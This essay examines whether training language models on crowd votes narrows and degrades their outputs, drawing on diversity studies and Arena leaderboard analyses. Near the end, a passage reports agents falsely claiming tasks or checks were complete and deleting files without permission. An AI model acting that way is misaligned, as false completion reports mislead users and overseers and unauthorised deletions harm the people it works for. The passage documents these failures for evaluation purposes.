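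A better test of whether experts discern quality would be to teach general readers to notice clichés and weak images, without telling them which passages came from AI. If they then preferred the same passages as the experts, and still did months later, they had probably been missing faults that mattered to them. If they noticed the clichés but kept their original preferences, their disagreement with the experts would look much more like a difference in taste.

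## Is it the votes that narrow the outputs?

A base model usually goes through several kinds of training before release, and any of them could make its answers more alike. Training on votes, which critics blame for bland AI writing, is only one of them.

If votes are the main cause, variety should fall mostly during preference optimisation and not much during supervised fine-tuning, which comes earlier and uses no votes. Variety should also fall among good answers. A model that stops giving tenants the wrong legal deadline becomes less varied, but only because it makes fewer mistakes.

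### Three ways of training Olmo 3

Most developers release only the finished model, so outsiders can't see when its answers became more alike. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the intermediate versions and training data of its Olmo 3 models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses these releases to compare a small base model with 12 versions trained from it.

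Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer. They were trained first on about 2.3 million example answers from two other AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then on about 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check.

Models in the Instruct line answer directly. Their training started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with 2.2 million examples from a broader range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. They were then trained on about 260,000 pairs, followed by the same last stage. The six RL-Zero models were trained with rewards starting from the base model, without the examples or the pairs.

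Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The prompts came from 15 tasks, including stories, news summaries, maths, programming and questions about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues used a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then measured semantic diversity, or variety of meaning:

diversity = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers

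Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they match. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. A score of 0 means all the answers have the same meaning, and a score near 1 means they have little in common. Across the 15 tasks, the base model averaged 0.32, the finished Think model 0.12 and the finished Instruct model 0.11.

On stories, the Think model's wording became more varied while the content became more similar. Its score for variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

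### Where the variety went

The table shows how much each stage changed semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's score:

| Task | Think: fine-tuning | Think: preference stage | Instruct: fine-tuning | Instruct: preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | −38 | −23 |
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Contested questions | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| Everyday chatbot requests | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |
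| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |
| Algebra | −63 | +5 | −10 | −42 |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all the narrowing in the Think line, but the preference stage caused about a third of it in the Instruct line. After the last stage, the Think model had 38% of the base model's diversity and the Instruct model had 34%. The RL-Zero models kept 93% on average.

These figures may understate how much preference optimisation can narrow outputs, because it came after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had left the Think model with only 38% of its variety and the Instruct model with 62%. The preference stage then removed more than a third of what the Instruct model had left. Karouzos and colleagues had no model that went straight from the base stage to preference pairs, and such a model might have lost much more variety at the preference stage.

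The Instruct line also shows that fine-tuning can restore variety. It began from a Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and the second, broader set of examples reduced the loss to 38%.

The results for stories are the strongest evidence against the claim that votes narrow outputs, since critics complain mainly about prose. The preference stage accounted for about 10% of the total loss of diversity in the Think line and 15% in the Instruct line. Most of the remaining loss occurred before preference training began.

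*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Liu that found the opposite pattern, in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference optimisation reduced it. After preference optimisation, all of a model's answers meant much the same thing on 40% to 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA. On the same test, Olmo 3's Instruct line lost 8% of its diversity at fine-tuning and 48% at the preference stage, while its Think line lost 66% at fine-tuning and 13% at the preference stage. Liu's finding can therefore be right for one model and wrong for another, depending on the examples each learned from.

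The Think models might also give similar answers because they reason in a set format first. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making them answer without reasoning. Diversity on stories rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, far below the base model's 0.54. Diversity on summaries of Reddit posts doubled, from 0.16 to 0.32, but an AI judge rated those summaries much lower, so some of the extra variety probably came from worse writing. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that the narrowing is built into the trained models rather than caused by the format.

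### Whose preferences?

Machines produced many of Olmo 3's preference pairs. One method, Delta Learning, treats a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's, without asking anyone to compare them. The Instruct line added pairs that a GPT model had judged. The study therefore tests the effect of preference optimisation more than the effect of human votes. People might choose familiar wording more or less often than these methods do.

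Votes may also have influenced the fine-tuning stage, because some of the examples came from models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained partly on people's preferences. If votes had narrowed GPT-4's answers, a model trained to imitate them would be narrowed too, even if it was never trained on votes directly. However, the Instruct line, which used GPT-4's answers, kept more variety at fine-tuning than the Think line, which learned from two reasoning models. Having only two source models probably mattered more than whether votes had shaped them.

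### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once across all 16 answers and once across only the correct ones. Suppose training lowers the first score from 0.20 to 0.10 and the second from 0.15 to 0.09. Diversity then falls by 0.10 across all answers and by 0.06 across the correct ones. About 60% of the loss is therefore a real narrowing of correct answers, and the other 40% comes from making fewer and less varied mistakes.

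By this method, real narrowing accounted for 83% of the loss of variety on prompts with strict instructions, such as a required format, and for 57% to 64% on maths. It accounted for 38% on one set of programming tasks and less than 10% on another. Most of the variety that the models lost in programming had consisted of programs that didn't work.

Those percentages cover training as a whole. The scores for correct answers in the Instruct line show what happened at each stage:

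| Diversity among correct answers | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference stage | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.119 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.057 |
| Geometry | 0.145 | 0.140 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| School word problems | 0.135 | 0.098 | 0.137 | 0.074 |

The algebra and geometry results fit the claim that votes narrow the outputs. Variety fell at the preference stage, including among right answers. The model's accuracy also fell at that stage, from 56% to 51% on algebra and from 26% to 23% on geometry. On school word problems, though, the preference stage restored variety and the last stage removed it.

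A chatbot that always solves an equation the same way is a problem mainly for developers who sample many answers and take the most common one. On the word problems, taking a majority of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the finished Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time, but its 16 answers were also so alike that they amounted to only a few independent votes.

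Summaries and stories have no answer key, so nobody can split their lost variety in this way. For news summaries, the Instruct line's preference stage removed 53% of the base model's variety, but the share that an AI judge preferred to a reference summary rose from 20% to 95%. Much of what disappeared may therefore have been poor summaries.

### What an AI judge can establish about stories

Karouzos and colleagues also estimated how many distinct stories each set of 16 contained. Their measure would be 1 if all the stories were the same and 16 if they had nothing in common. It fell from 6.9 for the base model to 2.6 for both finished models, and semantic diversity fell by about 63%. Yet GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

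Beating a base model is a low bar, because a base model may drift off topic or never write the requested story. The RL-Zero models, which kept almost all their variety, won only about half their comparisons with the base model. The judge's verdict is good evidence that the other training made models more competent at writing stories, but it does not show that they had to become so repetitive to get there.

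Most of that improvement also came before the preference stage. After fine-tuning alone, the Think model won 97% of its comparisons and the Instruct model 93%. Training on preference pairs raised the Instruct model to 97%. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the judge would prefer the later Instruct model's stories to the earlier one's about 70% of the time. That is a real gain by the judge's standard, but the preference stage also removed a further 9% of the base model's variety.

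However, the AI judge may not be a reliable measure of quality. Like a voter, it compared two stories at a time, so it could not detect that the same plot kept returning. Its preferences may also match those of general readers, who liked AI prose that trained readers rejected in Chakrabarty and colleagues' first experiment. Karouzos and colleagues treat the judge's scores only as supplementary evidence because using AI to judge creative work has known problems.

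### The Artificial Hivemind

Variety can also disappear across models. Jiang and colleagues, who collected the Infinity-Chat ratings, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts and sampled 50 answers to each. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Jiang and colleagues call this the Artificial Hivemind.

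In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues had 25 models write metaphors about time. They saw two main clusters on a two-dimensional map of the answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Models from rival companies may converge because raters everywhere share the same tastes, or because the models learned from the same web pages or from each other's output. Jiang and colleagues did not determine the cause.

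Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed that the answers formed two clusters, finding instead one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. They collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%. Rarer comparisons included thieves, trains and glaciers. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

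This does not make the models more original. Much of the tail came from answers that listed several metaphors, and among answers that offered only one, 85.1% used the river. Preference training would produce one overwhelming favourite if it inflated a modest majority. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that copied human writing faithfully might also use it very often.

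Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the comparison that made the similarity scores look high. Answers to unrelated prompts have a typical similarity of about 0.11. Jiang and colleagues offer this figure as a reference for the scale, not as a proper baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

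Neither team had human answers to compare with the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that AI had written most of them. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found a partial solution in an older dataset, where about three volunteers had answered each of 390 prompts in 13 languages. Davey and colleagues gave the same prompts to 23 openly available models:

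| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, answering repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between two models and two people. The models were more alike in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque, where the people were more alike. This gap of 0.093 is less than half the gap between two people and one model answering repeatedly. But many users consult the same chatbot, so one model's repetition affects them more than the difference between models does.

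Davey and colleagues used only three human answers per prompt, which is a small baseline, and did not separate good answers from poor ones. Some of the variety in the human answers may therefore come from poor answers, like the variety in the base model, and not be worth keeping. They also compared only released models, so we cannot tell from their results which stage of training made the models alike.

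### The examples a model imitates

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's answers even without preference training. The better their models fitted the example answers, the less varied their output became, and adding more examples of the same kind narrowed it further.

Springer and colleagues also compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" from Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. An AI judge labelled each story's location, genre, main character and other features, and the researchers measured how much those labels varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among the versions given further training, larger models wrote less varied ones. This may be because a larger model can copy a narrow set of examples more exactly. The comparison is weaker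 evidence about fine-tuning, because the developers had also trained those versions on preferences.

Springer and colleagues' explanation is that example answers teach two things at once. A model can be thought of as choosing a plan for its answer, such as a topic and setting, and then writing it:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(plan | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, plan)

The sum runs over all the plans the model might choose. Developers want fine-tuning to improve the second part, which is how well the model carries out a plan. But if half the example stories take place in a village, the model also learns to choose village settings.

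To keep the two apart, Springer and colleagues attached short labels for topic, action and characters to the documents in a model's original training. The fine-tuning examples had such labels too, but the model did not learn from them which labels to choose. When later given a prompt, it wrote its own labels first and then an answer to fit them. Models trained this way lost as little as one-sixth as much variety as ordinary fine-tuned ones. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap in variety with the base model. Changing how a model learns from examples therefore prevented most of the narrowing without changing anyone's votes.

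Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by how often two answers to the same prompt match, or by how similar they are on average. On three large public surveys, three of the four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After fine-tuning on enough real responses, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers and others less, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

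The paper also proves a limit on how far the two can differ:

|C(model) − C(examples)| ≤ √KL

C is the chance that two answers coincide, or their average similarity, and KL measures how poorly the model predicts the kind of answers in the examples. As KL shrinks to zero, the model's variety must approach that of its examples. This fits Olmo 3, where variety fell steeply with two teachers and partly recovered with a broader mix. Stories are much more complex than survey answers and short programs, so matching the variety of human fiction may take far more examples.

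### Elias in the lighthouse

AI models reuse certain names and settings in their stories, a pattern distinctive enough to trace through the training data. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, including an Olmo Think model, using requests as simple as "Write a story". They identified 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "lighthouse", at least one of which appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Half the stories contained a lighthouse. The name Elias was about 900 times as common as in a collection of recent English novels.

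Hamilton and Mimno then searched the data used to train Olmo 3 after its base stage. Of 78,958 stories, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words, or just under 4%. The share differed between stages:

| Training stage | Stories | Share with at least one of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference optimisation | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

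These figures give some support to the charge against preference training. The words are more than twice as common in the preferred answers as in the fine-tuning examples. Imitation alone cannot turn a 4% share into 88%, so something else must have magnified the pattern, and preference optimisation could have done so. If a model put one of these words in 3% of its stories and 63% of raters preferred such stories, training with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 could raise the share to about 86%.

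Nobody measured whether raters preferred stories with these words. Hamilton and Mimno counted the words only in the preferred answer of each pair, whereas preference optimisation trains the model on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, the pairs would not train the model to write about them. Fine-tuning also supplied about two-thirds of the stories that contain these words.

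Hamilton and Mimno suggest another explanation. Many of the other stories in the data contain copyrighted characters, crude humour or adult content. Training that steers a model away from such material could leave the lighthouse keeper as one of the few safe choices. They have not tested this, but if they are right, safety training rather than readers' taste made Elias so popular.

### How much of the charge survives

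The Olmo 3 results contradict the claim that votes are the main reason AI stories resemble each other. The model's stories had already lost about half their variety before preference training began. Better preference pairs would not recover most of that variety unless the developers also broadened the earlier training examples.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that preference optimisation can remove much of the variety that fine-tuning leaves. In algebra and geometry, it reduced variety among correct answers with no gain in accuracy. The effect could be larger in models that learn from more varied examples, because they would have more variety to lose. It is uncertain how much of the effect comes from human votes, since so many of the preferences used to train Olmo 3 came from machines.

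The evidence is weakest for the claim that this narrowing makes individual answers worse. The AI judge rated the Instruct line's stories as better after the preference stage, although skilled human readers might disagree. For now, the evidence better supports the complaint that the stories are repetitive.

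## What the vote records can show, and whether they can be corrected

Arena has millions of votes from real users, but each vote records only which answer the user chose, not why. Researchers have used these records to estimate how much of a model's score comes from its style, whether voters' standards change over time, and how few votes decide first place. Arena has also begun to supplement votes with measures that don't depend on what users like.

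### Style control

In August 2024, many people wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high on Arena and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) answered with style control, which adds features of the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log(odds that A wins) = (s_A − s_B) + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores. The four z values measure how much A's answer exceeds B's in length, lists, headings and bold text, and each w is the weight of the corresponding feature. To calculate a z value, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' counts by their sum, then rescales the result so that 1 is a typical difference. A gap of 20 tokens therefore produces a much larger z value between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33 before rescaling) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02).

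A computer estimates the scores and weights together. It can separate them because a model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. If models tend to do better against the same opponents when they write the longer answer, the regression attributes those extra wins to length. LMSYS's weights imply these advantages for a typical difference in each feature:

| Feature | Weight | Advantage in Arena points | Chance of beating an equal model |
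|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | 56% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 51% |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 51% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 50% |

Suppose model A wins 55% of its votes against model B, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.20 and a 35-point lead. If A's answers are typically one unit longer and contain one unit more lists, those two features add 0.249 + 0.031 = 0.28 to the log-odds. The difference between the models' own scores is then 0.20 − 0.28 = −0.08, so A trails by 14 points. If both models' answers had the same length and number of lists, A would be expected to win 48% of the time.

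When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent appeal of lists came from length, or from whatever made those answers long.

The adjustment moved some models a long way. The ranks below include ties:

| Model | All prompts | With style control | Hard prompts | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
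| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

These changes match what the complaints suggested, but that doesn't confirm the new order is right, because the regression contains no information about quality apart from the votes.

### Tone and emojis

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the answer's emoji count and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an AI model, sorted each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive.

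Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them as a joke. When the researchers adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting together, Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

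The weights on tone were much smaller than the weight on length (0.238), and the weight on emojis was practically zero (−0.004). This counts against Surge AI's claim that adding emojis is one of the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard, although the tone categories may have absorbed some of the effect of emojis. A model may gain votes by sounding enthusiastic, but there is no sign that it gains more by adding emojis to the same enthusiastic answer.

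### What an adjustment for style removes

Long answers are sometimes better. LMSYS gives the example of reasoning problems, where a model that writes out its steps produces a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. The regression doesn't measure correctness, so it may attribute some votes for correct answers to length. It would then lower the score of a model that wins votes by explaining things properly, as well as one that pads its answers.

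A single weight for length also assumes that extra length has the same value for every kind of request. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so it made unadjusted scores the default again on its search leaderboard. The weight may differ just as much between requests for legal explanations and requests for jokes.

LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. A trial could show some voters a full answer and others a shortened version with the same content, each next to the same rival answer. If the full version won more often, its length would be the reason. The existing records don't allow such a clean comparison, because the length of each answer depended on the model that wrote it.

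Style control also cannot detect a false statement. If the tenant compares two letters with the same length and formatting, every z value is zero and the adjustment does nothing. If she then picks the one with the wrong deadline because it sounds more like a lawyer, the model that wrote it gets full credit for the win.

### Voters became harder to please

A leaderboard that compares models over several years also needs voters to apply the same standards throughout. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions did not change, so any change in people's verdicts on a pair had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

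Voters judged both answers bad in an average of 17.1% of votes over the whole period, and that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder prompts explain little of the increase. After adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompt, Chen and colleagues still found a rise of 1.63 points a month. The rise was 1.90 points a month among voters who returned over at least a month, identified by their network address, so the increase did not come only from new kinds of people joining the site. Newcomers who arrived later also judged the same pairs more harshly on their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers did.

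Judging by the votes, the average model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet people rejected both answers about as often at the end of that period (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%). Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as AI improved elsewhere.

Voters' choices between the two answers were steadier. In 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, with no upward or downward trend. The share saying both answers were bad rose by 1.91 points a month over the same period. Choices were less stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points before partly recovering, but there were few votes and few models then.

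The drift can still affect a ranking. In Arena's formula, every vote must favour one model or count as a tie, and Chen and colleagues counted "both are bad" as a tie when they calculated their ratings. If the stronger model keeps winning 66.5% of the votes that name a winner, but those votes fall from 70% of the total to 56%, its lead shrinks from about 82 points to 65, although nobody has changed their mind about which model is better.

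### Correcting the drift with frozen models

Researchers can use unchanged models to measure the drift and subtract it. Suppose people reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in January and 22% in May, a rise of 7 points. If the rate for unchanged pairs that don't involve this model rose by 6 points over the same months, only 1 point of the model's rise is left to explain.

Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 unchanged models with plenty of votes. Before the correction, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and only three models still had a significant rise. A developer could use the same method to tell whether complaints about a chatbot reflect a real decline. The correction would be more exact if voters judged saved answers to fixed prompts, since people keep writing new prompts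 even when the model is unchanged.

Voters' choices can be stable without being correct. Chen and colleagues define the stronger model as the one with the higher Bradley-Terry rating, which is calculated from the same votes, so the steady 66.5% shows that voters kept preferring the same models. The figure would have been just as steady if voters had always preferred those models for their longer answers.

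The records also cannot show whether voters raised their standards or began to read more carefully and notice more faults. Closer reading would support the claim that votes track quality, but it should have made voters better at telling good answers from bad. If the stronger models really gave better answers, they should then have won a larger share of the decisive votes, and they did not.

### How few votes decide first place

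Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes they would have to remove to change the model in first place. Testing every possible combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. The results for several rankings were:

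| Ranking | Judges | Removals needed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In both decisive Arena votes, a version of GPT-4 lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results have the most influence because each vote pulls a model's score by the difference between the actual result and the expected one. If a leading model is expected to beat a weak one 90% of the time, a win pulls its score up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and a loss pulls it down by 0.9, so one loss cancels nine wins.

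Another AI model, GPT-5.1, judged that a typical user would have chosen differently in both votes. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior researcher, says in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that perhaps the voters "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention". But the voters may have had good reasons, since a weak model sometimes writes the better answer.

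Removing two votes at random would almost never change first place. Removing two votes chosen for their influence could change it only because the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, were practically tied. The same problem occurs in basketball, where the score settles who won each game. Removing 17 of 109,892 professional games was enough to change the top team in a ranking that used the same kind of formula. This sensitivity is a good reason to ignore who is first when the gap is small, but it is little evidence either way on whether voters recognise good answers.

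Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is sturdier because it has expert judges and carefully written questions. The experts are probably not the main reason, because the MT-Bench ranking was also fairly sturdy with an AI judge. Having only six models to rank probably helps too.

One proposed remedy is to ask voters how confident they are. This would reduce the influence of careless votes and capture some information about how strongly people feel, which an ordinary vote leaves out. The votes of the tenants who could barely understand the formal explanation of their agreement could then have counted for more than those of the fluent readers who only slightly preferred it.

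### Expert prompts and expert voters

DeepSeek V3, the AI model that LMArena uses to select votes for Arena's Expert leaderboard, is given only the prompt, and nobody checks the voter's qualifications. The leaderboard therefore may not offer expert judgement at the scale of a public vote.

Voters judge answers to their own prompts, so a prompt written by an expert should often come with an expert vote. LMArena describes the selected prompts as ones that people "at the forefront of their field" probably wrote, but some of the examples it published are questions about advanced subjects from users who didn't know the answer. One user asked for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it helps to prove that Nash equilibria exist, which is a question a student would ask. Another began by asking whether all organisms use exactly three kinds of ribosomal RNA, then accepted a correction.

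The occupational leaderboards work the same way. According to LMArena, a category leaderboard applies the ordinary ranking method to the conversations in that category. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts prompts by subject into fields such as medicine or law. The tenant's request for a letter would probably count towards the Legal and Government ranking, even though she has no legal training.

Selecting harder prompts could make the votes less reliable, depending on who asks the questions. Experts can probably judge the answers to advanced questions well, but if many of the people asking are students, the Expert leaderboard contains the questions on which voters are least able to notice a mistake and most likely to judge an answer by its length and confident tone. Either kind of voter could produce the wider gaps between models on these prompts.

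Arena could classify its voters. Scale Labs, part of a company that supplies training data, runs a similar comparison service called Showdown and uses people's résumés to sort them into 12 professions. A job title doesn't prove good judgement either, but it would let Arena compare lawyers' votes on legal prompts with everyone else's. Arena could also show some voters a pair of answers, one with a known error, and check whether those who write expert prompts are better at finding it.

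### Checking facts as well as counting votes

In July 2026 Arena added a measure of factual accuracy, which style control cannot detect. Arena extracts the factual claims from a sample of answers, and AI agents search the web to estimate the probability that each claim is true. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), a claim counts as true if credible online sources support it. The answer whose claims have the higher average probability wins the comparison, and a wider margin counts as a stronger win.

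Arena then fits one set of scores to both the votes and the fact-checks, weighting the votes 75% and the fact-checks 25%. On the fact-checks, an answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. A model could therefore do well on the fact-checks by refusing to answer, but users would vote against it.

Arena has checked more than 2 million claims. Answers on the text leaderboard contained five claims on average, and 87% of claims were true, which works out to about two false claims for every three answers. Answers to legal and government questions had the lowest accuracy of any field.

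Models that did well in votes were only slightly more likely to do well on facts. Arena also found that almost every developer's models had scored higher in votes over time, while only OpenAI's had steadily become more accurate. Google's Gemini 2.5 models were more accurate than their successors. A developer can evidently win more votes without making its models more truthful, which weakens the claim that votes are safe to train on. It does not refute that claim, because newer models may have improved in ways that fact-checking cannot measure, such as coding or understanding questions.

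The measure averages over claims without weighting them by importance. A letter with nine correct details and one wrong legal deadline would score about 90%, even though the deadline is the detail the tenant most needs. The combined ranking is optional, and Arena's ordinary leaderboard still does not include the fact-checks.

### Judging agents by what they do

AI agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks, are harder to judge from the finished answer. For its agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, Arena randomly assigns a model to each session and compares how sessions turn out with different models, instead of using pairwise votes. Random assignment makes it much easier to attribute a difference in results to the model than it is to attribute a difference in Arena's style regression to length.

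The leaderboard started with five measures: whether the user marked the task as a success, whether they praised the agent more than they complained, whether they accepted its attempts to fix mistakes, how quickly it recovered from command-line errors, and how often it tried to use a tool that did not exist. The first three still depend on what users notice and like, so an agent that convincingly pretends to have finished could do well on them.

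Arena has seen agents do this. When a request had several parts, agents sometimes left one unfinished and presented the result as complete, which Arena calls bluffing. In October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index that counts these deceptive claims of completion, along with unauthorised actions and false attributions. Arena compared 27 models in 90,000 sessions and reported that newer generations generally did better. Even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not. Most users would not discover that a check was never run, so their approval is weak evidence about this kind of failure.

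Automatic measures need correcting too. Arena says its original measure of command-line errors sometimes counted correct tests as failures. The measure also covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so models that made no errors got no credit. Arena replaced it in October. Arena's measure of how well agents respond to corrections had a similar flaw, because agents that made more mistakes had more chances to fix one. Arena changed that measure in September.

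### A study that would separate the positions

None of these corrections shows what training on votes does to a model. Arena has trained image generators on 5 million of its own votes, combined with scores for explicit criteria, and one of the generators reached second place on Arena's leaderboard. But that leaderboard uses the same kind of votes as the training, so a high rank cannot show whether the images improved by any other standard.

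A more informative study would train one base model on a broad set of example answers, then train one copy of it on crowd votes and another on expert judgements, and leave a third without preference training. The crowd and the experts would judge the same pairs of answers under the same conditions, so that any difference between the first two copies came from the judges' choices. A fourth copy could be trained on the votes of ordinary people who had ten minutes and a search engine for each pair. If it turned out like the expert-trained copy, the crowd had lacked time rather than ability.

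If experts agree with each other more than the crowd does, their reward model will give larger differences in score, and training will push the copy trained on their votes further from its starting point. The researchers should therefore adjust the KL penalty so that both copies move equally far. They should also repeat each kind of training several times, since two models trained on the same votes can differ by chance.

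The prompts should include questions with checkable facts, practical requests such as the deposit letter, and matters of taste such as a wedding speech. New judges from both groups would compare the copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote them. They would pick the better answer and say whether each one was acceptable, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend. Each comparison needs about 800 independent votes to have a reasonable chance of telling a true 55% preference from an even split, so each group would have to judge many prompts of each kind.

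People would then check the factual claims. This would be safer than using an AI judge, because Arena found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people prefer those same answers. The human judges would also compare sets of ten answers to the same prompt, which would reveal repetition that is not visible in a single comparison. Several weeks later, they would repeat some of their earlier comparisons, with the fact-checkers' findings attached to half of the repeats.

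The four positions predict different results:

| Position | Blind choices | Checked facts | Choices weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes track quality | Both groups prefer the crowd-trained copy to the one without preference training, and experts like it about as much as the expert-trained copy | The crowd-trained copy is at least as accurate as the others | Mostly the same |
| Votes reward appearance | The crowd prefers the crowd-trained copy and experts prefer the expert-trained one | The crowd-trained copy makes more false claims | Many in the crowd change their minds when they see the errors |
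| Optimising for votes makes outputs bland | The crowd-trained copy wins single comparisons but loses when judges see ten answers at once | Little difference | People tire of the crowd-trained copy's style |
| There is no single quality | Each group tends to prefer its own copy, and members of the same group also disagree | Little difference | Each person mostly repeats their own choice |

Comparing the expert-trained copy with the crowd-trained one would help to explain any blandness. If both became equally repetitive, the likely cause would be pooling people's judgements, as Branwen's objection to hiring editors implies. The crowd's taste would be a better explanation if the expert-trained copy stayed more varied.

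Different positions could be right for different kinds of prompt. Voters might reward appearance on legal questions, where most people cannot spot a wrong deadline, and express only their taste on wedding speeches. The researchers should therefore report each kind of prompt separately, because large differences between the copies could cancel out in an overall average if they ran in opposite directions.

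The result would be hardest to interpret if each group preferred its own copy, the copies were equally accurate and nobody changed their mind. The pluralists predict this, but the experts might also be seeing faults of craft, such as clichés, that the crowd had never learned to notice. Teaching half of the crowd to notice such faults and then repeating the comparison would help distinguish the two explanations.
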